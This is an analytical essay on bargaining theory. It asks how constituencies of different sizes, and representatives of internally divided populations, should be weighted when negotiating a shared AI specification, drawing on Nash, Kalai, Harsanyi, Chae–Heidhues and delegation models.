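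The answers can differ when the copies divide money and their utility is not proportional to the amount they receive. Suppose three identical people divide 1 unit of money, and an amount m gives each person a utility of m(2 − m), which rises quickly at first and levels off as m approaches 1. Since the three are identical, Nash's rule gives each of them 1/3, so any two together receive 2/3.

Now let one representative bargain for two of these people, with a weight of 2. If the representative applies the same utility function to the pair's total M, the rule maximises

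[M(2 − M)]² × (1 − M)(1 + M)

where the last two factors are the third person's utility from the remaining 1 − M. The maximum is at M ≈ 0.60. The pair loses about a tenth of its money by bargaining through the representative, although its weight matches its size.

The loss arises because the representative treats the pair as one person who holds all their money. A 1% increase in money raises this utility by 0.8% for someone with 1/3 of a unit, but by only 0.5% for someone with 2/3. The representative's utility function therefore describes someone already fairly well satisfied, so Nash's rule moves money towards the third person, who seems to gain more from it. But each person in the pair has only about 1/3 of a unit, so neither is any closer to being satisfied than the third person is.

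The problem disappears if utility is a power of the amount of money, such as its square root. A 1% increase in money then raises utility by the same percentage (0.5% for the square root) however much a person has. The pair gets 2/3 of the money whether it bargains as two people or as one party with a weight of 2.

For other utility functions, the representative can correct the error by valuing the total at what it's worth to each member. If the pair splits its money equally, a total of M is worth (M/2)(2 − M/2) to each member, and a weight of 2 on this utility restores the pair's share to 2/3. Once the equal split is fixed, the total is a shared decision, so Kalai's proof applies again.

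This could matter for an AI agreement that combines a specification with payments, such as compensation for constituencies whose industries lose business under the new rules. A payment of 1 billion dollars is 10 dollars per inhabitant in A and 250 in C. If A's weight already reflects its 100 million people, its representative should value the payment as 10 dollars for each of them. Valuing it as 1 billion dollars for a single person could make A seem to need money much less than its inhabitants do.

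### Splitting a party into identical parts

The same algebra applies when a party splits up. If a party with weight w splits into two parts with identical preferences and fallbacks, and the parts receive weights v and w − v, the party's gain g enters the product as g^v × g^(w − v) instead of g^w. These are equal, so the agreement stays the same, even if the two parts have different weights. For example, if A broke up into states of 60 million and 40 million people, both with A's preferences and fallback, their population weights would be 0.465 and 0.310. These add up to A's old weight of 0.775, so the agreement with B and C would not change.

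Splitting does make a difference when every seat has the same weight. According to *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, Kalai observed that under Nash's rule a player can often obtain more by dividing his interests between two nominally independent agents. In the three-constituency example, A has a third of the total weight when each constituency has one seat. Four seats would raise A's share to two thirds, but the compromise specification would still be chosen, because A's weight must exceed 0.7 to change the outcome. A fifth seat would raise A's weight to 0.714 and give it a 5% chance of its ideal. With 100 seats against one each for B and C, A would have a 93% chance of its ideal, and B and C would each have an expected gain of less than 0.05.

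Conversely, identical parties that merge lose influence unless the merged party keeps their combined weight.

A formula that sets weights by size removes the advantage of splitting only if the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole, so the weight has to be proportional to whatever the formula measures. Weights based on the square root of population fail this test. They give A, B and C relative weights of 10, 5 and 2, so A has 59% of the total. If A split into four identical states of 25 million people, each would have a relative weight of 5. Together they would have 20 out of 27, or 74%, which is enough to move the agreement away from the compromise. Like weights proportional to population, weights proportional to economic output or to the number of AI chips would remove the advantage of splitting, provided the parts divide the output or the chips between them.

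Treutlein applies the same requirement to evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents in distant parts of a very large universe could gain by taking each other's values into account, even though they can never contact each other. An agent that reasons similarly to others can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that they will cooperate too. Because no agent knows exactly who the others are, the parties in Treutlein's weighted Nash solution are types of agents. A type consists of an agent's values and circumstances, and Treutlein gives each type a probability.

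The number of types depends partly on how finely one describes the agents. Suppose one type has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. A finer description might split the first type into agents near red stars and agents near yellow stars, with a probability of 0.3 each, even though both groups have the same goals and abilities. If every type had equal weight, this irrelevant split would raise the first type's combined share of the weight from 1/2 to 2/3. Treutlein uses the weights that Harsanyi and Selten derived, which equal the probabilities, so the first type keeps 0.6 under either description. He adds that these weights also seem fair from the point of view of agents who do not yet know their type, since a more probable type can expect to occupy more of the universe. However, he thinks fairness could also depend on other things, such as how much each type contributes to the compromise.

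Bargaining between moral theories raises the same issue. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt treat a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct as if parts of her, each committed to one theory, were bargaining over what to do. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty-based theory. If she then distinguishes two versions of utilitarianism that agree about every option she faces, giving each theory equal weight would double utilitarianism's weight relative to the duty-based theory. Weights equal to her credences would leave the decision unchanged, because the two versions would share the 0.6. If the versions disagree about some of the options, they are no longer copies, and the split can legitimately change the outcome.

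### Whether copies ought to count

Kalai's theorem does not favour any set of weights, since population weights, square-root weights and equal weights all correspond to some number of seats. If A had twice C's weight because its negotiators were more patient, two copies of A's representative against one of C's would describe that too. The proof gives no reason to allocate the bargainers' seats by population.

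One can even reject the idea that copies should matter. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its best attainable gain. For a shared decision, this fraction is the same for a party and all its copies, so adding copies has no effect. In the three-constituency example, the rule selects the compromise whether A has one seat or 100. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* shows that adding copies does change the result if they can divide their party's gain freely. When two parties divide 1 unit, each gets 1/2 under the rule, but if one party becomes two people who split its gain, each of the three people gets 1/3.

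Treutlein considers the immunity a fault. He imagines two players with the same utility function who must divide a surplus of 1 with a third player. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives 1/2 to their shared goal, which seems wrong to him because there are two of them. If their goals were separate, they would receive 1/3 each, or 2/3 in total. Nash's rule gives 2/3 to the shared goal, which he describes as effectively a third of the surplus for each player.

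That description is misleading for a shared decision. Both members of the pair care about the same goal, so each gets the full 2/3 of their best outcome, while the third player gets 1/3. If the three were dividing money instead, a weight of 2 for the pair could give everyone the same amount. Someone who wanted all three players to get the same fraction would choose 1/2, which is what Nash's rule gives if the pair has only one seat. To defend 2/3, Treutlein would need to argue that a loss to the pair is worse because two people suffer it. That is an ethical claim about the number of people affected, which Kalai's theorem neither supports nor undermines.

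## Whether a group bargains as one party or as many

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi pointed out that people can do worse by bargaining together than by bargaining separately. Suppose three people divide 1 unit of money. Each values money in proportion to the amount, and nobody gets anything unless all three agree. Nash's rule gives each person 1/3. If two of them merge into one party with the same weight as the outsider, the outsider's share rises to 1/2 and each member of the pair gets only 1/4. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox.

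In pure bargaining, nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. Each person can already block the deal alone, so two people who merge gain no blocking power and count as one bargainer instead of two. This seems paradoxical because people usually join forces to get more. A union strengthens its members, for example, because a firm can replace one worker more easily than the whole workforce. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, observes that the cases behind this intuition are usually not pure bargaining.

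The same effect occurs on a larger scale when A, B and C divide 129 million dollars equally. A's inhabitants get 43 cents each through their single representative, but they would get a dollar each if all 129 million people bargained separately. How much a group loses by bargaining as one party depends on that party's weight, and economists disagree about what the weight should be.

### The same weight for every group

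Chae and Heidhues (2001), in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, give every group the same total weight and split it equally among the group's members. With p groups, a member of a group of size c therefore has a weight of 1/(pc). The rule maximises the product of everyone's gains, each raised to the power 1/c. This is the same as maximising the product of the groups' geometric mean gains (for two members, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their gains).

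Each member of the pair has a weight of 1/4 and the outsider has 1/2, and they divide the money in the same proportions. Chae and Heidhues accept the paradox as a consequence of their solution, in which forming a group does not benefit its members in pure bargaining. For a shared decision such as a specification, if everyone in A has the same preferences and fallback, they all have the same gain, which is also the geometric mean of their gains. A, B and C then have equal weights, whatever their populations.

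*A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) derives this rule from efficiency, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and two conditions that replace Nash's symmetry axiom. The first, symmetry within groups, requires that two members of a group who are in the same position receive the same gain. The second, symmetry between groups, applies to two groups that each consist of interchangeable people, all with the same disagreement payoff. If the groups could always swap their gains per member, the members of both must receive the same gain.

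Under the second condition, a group's size does not affect its share. If utilities are rescaled so that the whole unit of money is worth 4 to each member of the pair and 2 to the outsider, then giving each member of the pair a gain of a and the outsider a gain of b takes a/4 + a/4 + b/2 = (a + b)/2 of the money. Swapping a and b takes the same amount, so the condition applies and all three people must have equal gains. Efficiency then requires each gain to be 1, which corresponds to 1/4 of the money for each member of the pair and 1/2 for the outsider. Since the rule does not depend on the scale of utilities, it must give the same shares on the original scale.

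The swap treats a gain for two people as interchangeable with the same gain for one person, and anyone who thinks the number of people matters will object to that. They need not reject any other condition on the list, because, as Bergantiños and colleagues note, Nash's original rule, with an equal weight for every person, fails only symmetry between groups.

Chae and Heidhues had reached the rule by a different route. They require that a member of a group of interchangeable people get what she would get as its sole representative if every other member received the same gain as she did. In the example, the representative of the pair gains a, which leaves 1 − 2a for the outsider, and the product a(1 − 2a) is largest at a = 1/4. This condition already assumes that a delegate for two people counts as one bargainer, though the idea behind it, that delegating the talks should change nothing, sounds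 reasonable.

Bergantiños and colleagues also prove that five formulas for dividing gains among groups, designed for a wider class of games, agree with the Chae–Heidhues solution in pure bargaining. This supports the solution less than it seems to, because four of the five build on a formula by the game theorist Guillermo Owen, which treats groups symmetrically from the start.

They concede that the paradox makes such a solution inadequate in some situations, but think it matters less when the groups are fixed and members cannot leave. Their example is countries, each a coalition of local governments, that negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. A province that cannot negotiate separately cannot choose whether to merge.

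If people cannot leave A, their incentive to leave is no longer a problem, but a person in A who receives a small fraction of what a person in C receives will probably still object to her share.

### The right to talk

According to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership*, Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by saying that treating a group as a single bargainer reduces its several "rights to talk" to one, which benefits the outsiders. The phrase is vague in an axiomatic theory, which does not model talking, but exact in models of offers and replies.

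In a model by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen person proposes a division in each round. If everyone else accepts, the talks end. If anyone refuses, another round follows with probability ρ; otherwise the talks collapse and everyone gets their disagreement payoff. As ρ approaches 1, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

When the parties divide a fixed sum and have no fallback, each person's expected share equals her chance of being the proposer. Call the share a and the chance μ. When someone else proposes, she is offered ρa, since that is what refusing would be worth to her. When she proposes, she offers the others ρ times their expected shares, or ρ(1 − a) in total, and keeps 1 − ρ(1 − a). Her expected share therefore satisfies

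a = μ(1 − ρ + ρa) + (1 − μ)ρa

which simplifies to a = μ. With three separate people and ρ = 0.9, for example, a proposer offers 0.3 to each of the others and keeps 0.4. Each person proposes a third of the time, so each expects 1/3.

Bergantiños and colleagues adapt this model to groups. A group is chosen at random, with equal probability for each, and then one of its members is chosen to make the proposal. Each member of the pair now proposes with probability 1/4 and the outsider with probability 1/2, and these are their expected shares. As ρ approaches 1, the outcome approaches the Chae–Heidhues solution, even in problems that are not simple divisions. The same is true if each group must first agree internally on its proposal, which is closer to how a delegation works.

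Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, makes the chance that a group's proposal goes to the vote proportional to the group's size. Each group still agrees on its proposal internally. The pair's proposal goes to the vote with probability 2/3, and each member of the pair is equally likely to have written it. Each person's proposal therefore goes to the vote with probability 1/3, whether or not she has joined a group. In pure division each of the three gets 1/3, so merging does not reduce anyone's share.

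The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing what people produce together, provides another argument for weights proportional to size. It gives each person the average of what she adds on arrival, if people arrive in random order. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, cite a result by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet about groups whose resources are worthless until every member is present. Each group's members then have the same combined Shapley value as if the group had bargained as a single player with a weight equal to its size. In the three-person division, the last person to arrive completes the agreement and receives the whole unit. She belongs to the pair two times out of three, so the pair receives two thirds of the unit on average.

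Outside pure bargaining, a group can earn something without the others, so merging may benefit its members even when the merged party has only the same weight as any other single party. Vidal-Puga takes an example from Stefan Krasa, Akram Temimi and Nicholas Yannelis, in which two people consider merging before they bargain with a third. In one version, the two can earn 2.5 by themselves. The Shapley value gives each of them about 1.22 if they bargain separately, but each gets 1.25 if they merge. Merging helps them because the third person adds more to either of them alone than to both together, and can no longer join only one of them.

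In the other version, the two hold private information and can earn only 2 together without the third person. Bargaining separately gives each of them about 1.135. If they merge, they can create a surplus of 0.5 with the third person. Half of this surplus would raise their total to 2.25, or 1.125 each, so they lose slightly by merging. With a weight of 2 against the third person's 1, they get two thirds of the surplus, which raises each one's total to about 1.167, and merging again leaves them better off.

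*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2012), the published version of the model, shows that size weights remove the paradox in convex games, where a person's contribution never shrinks as the group she joins grows. Pure bargaining is convex because nobody adds anything until the last person completes the agreement. The version of the example with private information is also convex.

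Size weights have their own weakness, because a party can gain weight by adding members who contribute nothing. Vidal-Puga describes two people who must agree in order to divide 1 unit, and a third whose consent nobody needs. If the third joins the second, the first person's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while the second gets 7/12 and the third gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this result by arguing that the third person may still have bargaining power, and quotes the economists Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz on the advantage of having to check with one's wife or husband before agreeing.

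If a rule calculates weights from a list of members, a bloc could increase its bargaining weight by recruiting anyone willing to sign. The agreement would therefore need to define who counts as a member before anyone had a reason to recruit.

### Powers of group size

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, characterise a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group of size c is proportional to c^α, for some constant α of at least 0. In pure bargaining, the Chae–Heidhues solution corresponds to α = 0, which gives groups equal weight, and Vidal-Puga's model corresponds to α = 1, which weights groups in proportion to their size.

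Chae and Moulin derive the family from a consistency axiom and a few invariance and monotonicity conditions. Consistency axioms, such as Lensberg's, relate a rule's outcomes for different sets of bargainers. Applied to groups, such an axiom would keep the ratio between two groups' weights the same regardless of which other groups were bargaining.

A power of size can then arise as follows. Suppose the ratio between two groups' weights also stays the same when both groups grow by the same whole-number factor. If going from one member to two multiplies a group's weight by r, going from two to four must multiply it by r again. A group of four then has r² times the weight of a single member, a group of eight has r³ times, and so on, with a similar pattern for every other factor. If larger groups never have less weight than smaller ones, weight must be proportional to size raised to the power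 α, where 2^α = r.

Neither this argument nor Chae and Moulin's axioms determine α, so a further condition is needed. One candidate is that a group should neither gain nor lose by merging or splitting. The pair has weight 2^α and the outsider has weight 1, so each member of the pair gets a share of 2^α/[2(2^α + 1)].

| Population exponent α | Each member of the merged pair | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
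| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

The merger leaves the members' position unchanged only if α = 1. If a group of size c splits into k equal parts, their combined weight is k × (c/k)^α, which is k^(1 − α) times the group's original weight. This factor is above 1 when α is below 1, so the group gains by splitting, as A did under square-root weights.

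When α is above 1, groups gain by merging instead. With α = 2, the relative weights of A, B and C are 10,000, 625 and 16, so B and C together hold 6.0% of the total. If they merged into one constituency of 29 million people, their relative weight would be 841, or 7.8%. Whoever stays outside loses the share that the merged group gains. In the table, the outsider's share falls from 1/3 to 1/5, so each of the three people has a reason to merge with another before the other two merge without her.

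### Cooperating without giving up a seat

The paradox assumes that a group has to act as one player. Imai describes a model, developed with Naoki Watanabe, that drops this assumption. People who will divide a dollar can first sign a binding contract about how to share whatever they receive. They then bargain as individuals, each proposing and voting based on what her final share would be. If utility is proportional to money, everyone signs a contract with everyone else, but the shares are the same as they would be without contracts.

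If the pair in Harsanyi's example agree to pool their money and split it equally but keep their separate seats, each still gets 1/3 at the table. They put 2/3 into the pool and take out 1/3 each. The drop to 1/4 therefore comes from giving up a seat, not from cooperating.

This neutrality depends on utilities being proportional to money. In Imai's example, one person values money in proportion to the amount, while the other two value it at its square root. Nash's rule gives the first person 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. The paradox returns if the other two bargain through one representative who also has a square-root utility, because their combined share drops from 1/2 to 1/3.

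However, they can raise it to 2/3 with a contract that promises one of them an amount proportional to the square of the pair's total. Her utility is the square root of that amount, so it is proportional to the total, and she now bargains like someone who isn't averse to risk. Any offer she accepts is also good enough for her partner, so the outsider has to satisfy the tougher of the two. A suitable contract can leave both better off.

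The contract works as if the pair had hired a tough negotiator. Imai acknowledges that it is artificial in that most of its terms concern totals that will never occur. The partners therefore have little reason to object to strange terms. Imai suggests that the advantage might disappear if the partners had to wait until after the main negotiation to settle how to share the money.

### One seat or several for a bloc of states

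Ten states of equal size negotiate over how to divide a fund of 100 million dollars that will compensate industries affected by an AI specification. All ten must agree, and each values money in proportion to the amount it receives. If they bargain separately, each gets 10 million dollars. Five of them are considering bargaining as a bloc.

If the bloc takes one seat with the same weight as any other, each of the six parties gets 16.7 million dollars, which leaves 3.3 million for each member of the bloc. With square-root weights, each member would receive 6.2 million, which is still a loss. The five outside states gain in both cases, so they have good reason to welcome the bloc and to insist that it count only once.

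A bloc on these terms would probably not last if its members could leave. The first to leave would get 14.3 million dollars as one of seven parties, and the shares of the four who stayed would rise slightly, to 3.6 million each. *Bargaining and membership* models such decisions by letting members leave or rejoin a group, one at a time, whenever this raises their own payoff. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga prove that the process never cycles and always reaches a point where nobody wants to move. In this example, it ends with ten separate states.

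A single seat could still make sense if the bloc improved its members' fallback. Suppose the five could secure 40 million dollars together if the talks failed, but nothing separately. With one of six equal weights, the bloc would get its 40 million plus a sixth of the remaining 60 million, for a total of 50 million. Each member would then get 10 million, the same as with separate seats and no bloc. A single equal seat would leave the bloc better off than this if its fallback were above 40 million, and worse off if it were below.

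Otherwise the five would do better to coordinate and keep their seats. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga give the example of party groups in the European Parliament, which usually don't act as single agents. Their members don't commit to the same policy on every issue, but the group makes it easier for them to reach agreements that benefit everyone.

The last option is one seat with five times the weight. Every state then gets 10 million dollars, so the bloc can decide on other grounds, such as the cost of maintaining five delegations. The same method works for any initial weights in a division of this kind, as long as a merged party gets the sum of its members' weights and the parts of a divided party share its old weight.

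The difficulty is that weights would then depend on history as well as size. If initial weights were proportional to the square root of population, a union of four equal states would count twice as much as a single country with the same total population, even if the two wanted the same specification. Only initial weights proportional to size avoid this.

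## Representatives of people who disagree with one another

Weighting each representative by their constituency's population gives the same result as everyone bargaining in person only if the people in each constituency have identical preferences. If they disagree, the result depends on what their representative reports.

Suppose constituency G has two members, Greta and Gus, and constituency H has one, Hal. They must choose between specifications P and Q, and cannot use a lottery to decide.

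| | Greta's gain | Gus's gain | Hal's gain | Product of the three gains | G's average gain | Product if G reports its average with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.054 | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 0.4 | 0.096 |

If all three bargain for themselves, Nash's rule selects Q. If Greta and Gus send a representative who reports their average gain and has a weight of 2, the rule selects P. Hal gains 0.6 either way, so the change from Q to P affects only Greta and Gus. Gus gains only a quarter of what he would have gained by bargaining for himself.

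Allowing lotteries would not remove the discrepancy. Three people bargaining directly would choose P with probability 4/15 and Q otherwise, while the representative would still choose P with certainty.

### Why an average overstates a divided group's gain

Nash's rule adds the logarithms of the gains. For P, the logarithms of Greta's and Gus's gains are −0.105 and −2.303, which sum to −2.408. The representative averages the gains to get 0.5 and counts the logarithm of 0.5 twice, which gives −1.386. The logarithm flattens as gains grow, so Greta's 0.4 above the average adds less than Gus's shortfall of 0.4 takes away. The logarithm of an average therefore exceeds the average of the logarithms unless all members gain the same amount, as they do under Q.

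When disagreement is mild, the average overstates the group's gain only slightly. The proportional error is roughly half the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, so a standard deviation of 10% of the mean produces an error of about 0.5%. Under P, the standard deviation is 80% of the mean. The product would be the same if Greta and Gus each gained 0.3, so the reported 0.5 is two thirds too high.

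The average would be the right report if Greta compensated Gus. If both value money in proportion to the amount, she could pay him the equivalent of 0.4 under P, leaving each of them with 0.5. Both would then prefer P to Q, and the product of the three gains would be 0.150, as the representative calculated. Harstad (2008), in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules*, treats each country as its median voter and defends this by noting that differences within a country would not matter when side payments are available. But this works only if the compensation is actually paid. A government might compensate firms that lose business under an AI specification, but it is harder to see what it could pay people who object to how a system answers questions about their religion.

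### Reporting the geometric mean

Without such payments, a different report restores the equivalence. Let a constituency have n members with gains g₁ to gₙ. Its representative reports their geometric mean,

G = (g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ)^(1/n)

and has a weight of n. In the weighted product, this report appears as Gⁿ, which is g₁ × g₂ × … × gₙ. If every representative does the same, the weighted product contains each person's gain exactly once. It is therefore the product that Nash's rule would maximise if everyone bargained directly, and the same agreement comes out on top.

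In the example, G's representative reports 0.3 for P and 0.4 for Q. The weighted products are 0.3² × 0.6 = 0.054 and 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.096, the same as in the direct negotiation. The Chae–Heidhues solution also uses the geometric mean of a group's gains, but gives every group the same weight. Outside bargaining, *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018) similarly represents a family's choices by the product of its members' utilities.

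The boundaries between constituencies don't affect the result when representatives report geometric means, but they do when representatives report averages. If Gus and Hal form a constituency and Greta bargains alone, the average report gives 0.9 × 0.35² = 0.110 for P and 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.100 for Q, so P wins. If Greta and Hal form a constituency and Gus bargains alone, P gets 0.056 and Q gets 0.100, so Q wins. The geometric mean gives 0.054 for P and 0.096 for Q under every grouping.

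*The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) studies rules that first combine preferences within districts and then combine the districts' preferences, weighted by population. Mori proves that no such rule can make the result independent of how the districts are drawn while also respecting unanimous preferences, treating all people alike and treating all options alike. The proof applies when there are at least three options and preferences over lotteries follow expected utility.

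One of Mori's examples uses a rule, closely related to the one Peitler defends, that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. One person ranks x highest and y lowest, a second is indifferent between all options, and a third ranks y highest and x lowest. If the rule adds up all three people's utilities directly, x and y tie. If the first two people share a district, their combined preference, once rescaled, is the same as the first person's but counts for two people, so x wins by two to one.

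The geometric mean avoids this because the representative passes on a list of gains measured from disagreement, which has a fixed zero and shows how strongly the district holds its preference. In Mori's model, a district's combined preference has the same form as a person's and includes neither. Once lotteries are available, the representative's preferences also have to break the rules of expected utility. The lottery with a 4/15 chance of P gives Greta an expected gain of 0.533 and Gus 0.32, and the geometric mean of these is 0.413. This is higher than the 0.3 for P or the 0.4 for Q, so the representative must prefer the lottery to both of its outcomes. A representative who weighted 0.3 and 0.4 by their probabilities would get 0.373 and choose Q over the lottery. The preference for randomising comes here from two people who each gain something by it, though Peitler would consider it a defect.

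The representative also could not simply report the group's favourite agreement, because the groups' favourites determine the joint choice only when they are identical. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (2024) studies electorates that divide a budget among candidates by maximising the product of voters' utilities. If two separate electorates choose the same division, they also choose it when they vote together, because each electorate's product is largest there. However, a candidate can receive the largest share in both electorates and still end up with a smaller share in the combined vote, even if both electorates rank the candidates' shares in the same order.

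### What the representative would have to know

A representative can calculate a geometric mean from the members' individual utilities without a common scale for comparing them. If Gus's utilities were ten times as large, G's average would be 0.95 for P and 2.2 for Q, and a representative using the average would switch from P to Q. The geometric means for P and Q would both rise by a factor of √10, so their order would stay the same. The average therefore depends on a comparison between Greta and Gus that the theory of utility does not provide.

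The zero point does matter, because each member's gain has to be measured from her own disagreement payoff. Suppose the representative measures both members' gains from a baseline that is 0.5 too low, perhaps because the government assumes that people would fare worse without an agreement than they would. The gains under P become 1.4 and 0.6, and those under Q become 0.9 each. The products are 0.84 and 0.81, so P wins even with a geometric mean. If one government uses a pessimistic baseline and another a realistic one, their reports are not comparable, even though both follow the same formula.

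No government could ask 100 million people for their utilities, but it could estimate the geometric mean from a random sample, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is an average of logarithms. People who gain almost nothing would strongly affect the estimate. If one person in a hundred gains 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the geometric mean falls by about 7%, and a sample of a few hundred could easily contain too many or too few such people.

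A more serious problem arises if anyone loses, because the product rule doesn't work with negative gains. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* therefore gives the whole family a utility of −1 if any member's utility is negative, however well the others do. In a population of 100 million, someone will prefer no agreement to every specification offered, and strict equivalence with direct bargaining would give that person a veto. The parties could avoid this by averaging gains within broad categories of people, but the averages would still hide disagreement within each category.

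Members would also have reason to lie. If Greta claims that Q gives her 0.2 instead of 0.4, the product for Q falls to 0.048, and P wins with 0.054.

### Majority rule and the median member

A majority often elects a representative who argues for what the majority wants, or roughly for what the median voter wants. Governments rarely report any kind of mean of their citizens' preferences.

Suppose A, B and C can agree only on a strict specification, a loose one, or a lottery between the two. Each person gains 1 from the specification she prefers and 0 from the other. In A, 51 million people prefer the strict one and 49 million prefer the loose one. Everyone in B and C prefers the loose one. Each constituency's weight is proportional to its population.

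| What A's representative reports | Probability of the strict specification |
|---|---|
| The majority's gain | 77.5% |
| The average gain | 0% |
| The geometric mean of the gains | 39.5% |

If all 129 million people bargained directly, the probability would be 51/129, or 39.5%, the same as with the geometric mean. Under majority rule it is 100/129, or 77.5%, because the 49 million people in A who want the loose specification add to the weight of a representative who argues against it. The likely winner is then a specification that 60% of the combined population opposes.

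The average report errs in the opposite direction. A's average gain is 0.51 from the strict specification and 0.49 from the loose one, so its representative seems almost indifferent and concedes everything to B and C, who care a great deal. The 51 million people on the losing side get nothing. Reporting an average therefore does not always help the larger constituency, because a deeply but evenly divided country can appear indifferent.

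### Choosing a representative tougher than oneself

So far the representative has reported someone's actual preferences, but the members may do better with one whose preferences differ from their own. *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* argues that a principal who pays an agent a share of the result, plus a bonus if the talks fail, should make the share small and the bonus large.

For example, suppose two parties divide 1 unit, and one of them, the principal, sends an agent who gets a fraction s of what he secures, or a bonus b if there is no agreement. Nash's rule then maximises (sx − b)(1 − x), so the agent secures x = (1 + b/s)/2. If s is 10% and b is 0.05, he secures 0.75. The principal keeps 0.675 after paying him, rather than the 0.5 she would have got by bargaining herself, and she never pays the bonus because the parties reach agreement.

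Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, obtains a similar effect without special contracts. Two nations each divide one unit of resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. A decisive voter in each nation, the principal, appoints a citizen to negotiate. Citizens' taste for the private good ranges from 0 to 1, and in Segendorff's numerical example both principals have a taste of 0.2.

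| Arrangement | Negotiator's taste for the private good | Resources each nation gives to the public good | Each principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 0.80 | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate themselves | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.340 |
| Agents negotiate, but principals decide if talks fail | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.327 |
| Agents negotiate and also decide if talks fail | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.223 |

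An agent who cares less about the public good would provide less of it if the talks failed. If he has the authority to decide how much to provide in that case, appointing him lowers the other side's disagreement payoff, so the other side concedes more. But both principals reason this way, so they appoint agents who care so little for the public good that each nation provides less of it than it would without negotiation. Segendorff compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In a further essay, principals can also choose how much power to give their agents, and in equilibrium they give them full power.

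If the public good were safety research and the private good were faster deployment, two governments' choice of negotiators could lead to an agreement on AI that is worse than no agreement. The danger is greatest when the negotiator will also run AI policy if the talks fail. Limiting a negotiator's authority to the talks prevents the worst outcome in Segendorff's model, though the principals would still do better by negotiating themselves.

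Tougher representatives don't always secure a larger share. In Quérou (2010), *Group Bargaining and Conflict*, two groups divide a surplus that each will spend on a good shared by its own members. Members differ in how much they value the good. Each group elects a representative by majority vote, and the two representatives negotiate under Nash's rule unless either starts a costly conflict, such as a strike or a lobbying campaign. In the negotiation, a representative's valuation multiplies both the share and the disagreement payoff, so it cancels out and doesn't affect the division. The choice of representative matters only because it determines whether the groups negotiate.

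Suppose both groups have seven members. In the first, three members value the whole surplus at 1 and the other four value it less. In the second, the highest valuation is 0.9. Negotiation would give each group half the surplus. In a conflict, only the members with the highest valuation in each group make an effort, and the first group has a 52.6% chance of winning. Its three highest-valuation members would each make an effort worth 0.083 and end up with 0.443 on average, so they prefer to negotiate and get 0.5. The other four would make no effort, so they prefer a 52.6% chance of the whole surplus to a certain half. Because these four are the majority, the group fights.

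The kind of delegate that members choose also depends on how many parties must agree. In Harstad's model, districts vote on a public project and can compensate one another. A reluctant delegate gets better terms within the majority coalition, because a delegate who values the project at one unit less pays one unit less towards it, but an enthusiastic delegate is more likely to be included in the coalition. Districts send enthusiasts when a small majority can decide, because inclusion is then worth more. They send sceptics when almost everyone must agree, and these delegates reject projects that would have benefited the districts as a whole.

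Harstad suggests that this fits the European Union. The Council usually needs unanimity or a large majority, and it has a reputation for being more attached to the status quo than the Parliament. Klumpp (2010) finds that if constituencies differ enough, voters may choose representatives who want less change than the voters themselves do, even under simple majority rule, as insurance against extreme policies.

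An AI specification that needs every constituency's consent is at the unanimous end of this scale, so the model predicts reluctant delegates on all sides. Lowering the threshold could help, and Harstad (2004), in *Majority rules and incentives*, finds that members choose delegates like themselves only under one majority rule. When districts differ in size, getting members to choose this way also requires weighted votes or double majorities. But a constituency that can be outvoted loses the protection that the weighted Nash solution gives it. A constituency could also check its delegate by requiring a vote at home on the final text, although Cardona and Ponsatí (2015) show that a group's majority prefers full delegation when it can pick the delegate.

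### How much people disagree within countries

All these problems would be minor if nations mostly disagreed with each other and not internally. Recent surveys, however, find wide disagreement inside countries.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, come closest to asking about a specification. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked each to choose between AI responses to 20 everyday requests. The responses differed in whether they reflected religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed individual self-expression or security. In all five countries most people fell near the middle, but a substantial share preferred each of the four possible combinations of values, so no country had a single position that a representative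 could simply have reported.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 people's own descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Some people wanted guardrails and others objected to them. Even those who asked for truthfulness disagreed about what it meant, with some wanting sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. The respondents came from 75 countries, but all were English-speaking crowdworkers, so the study is better evidence of disagreement in general than of differences between nations.

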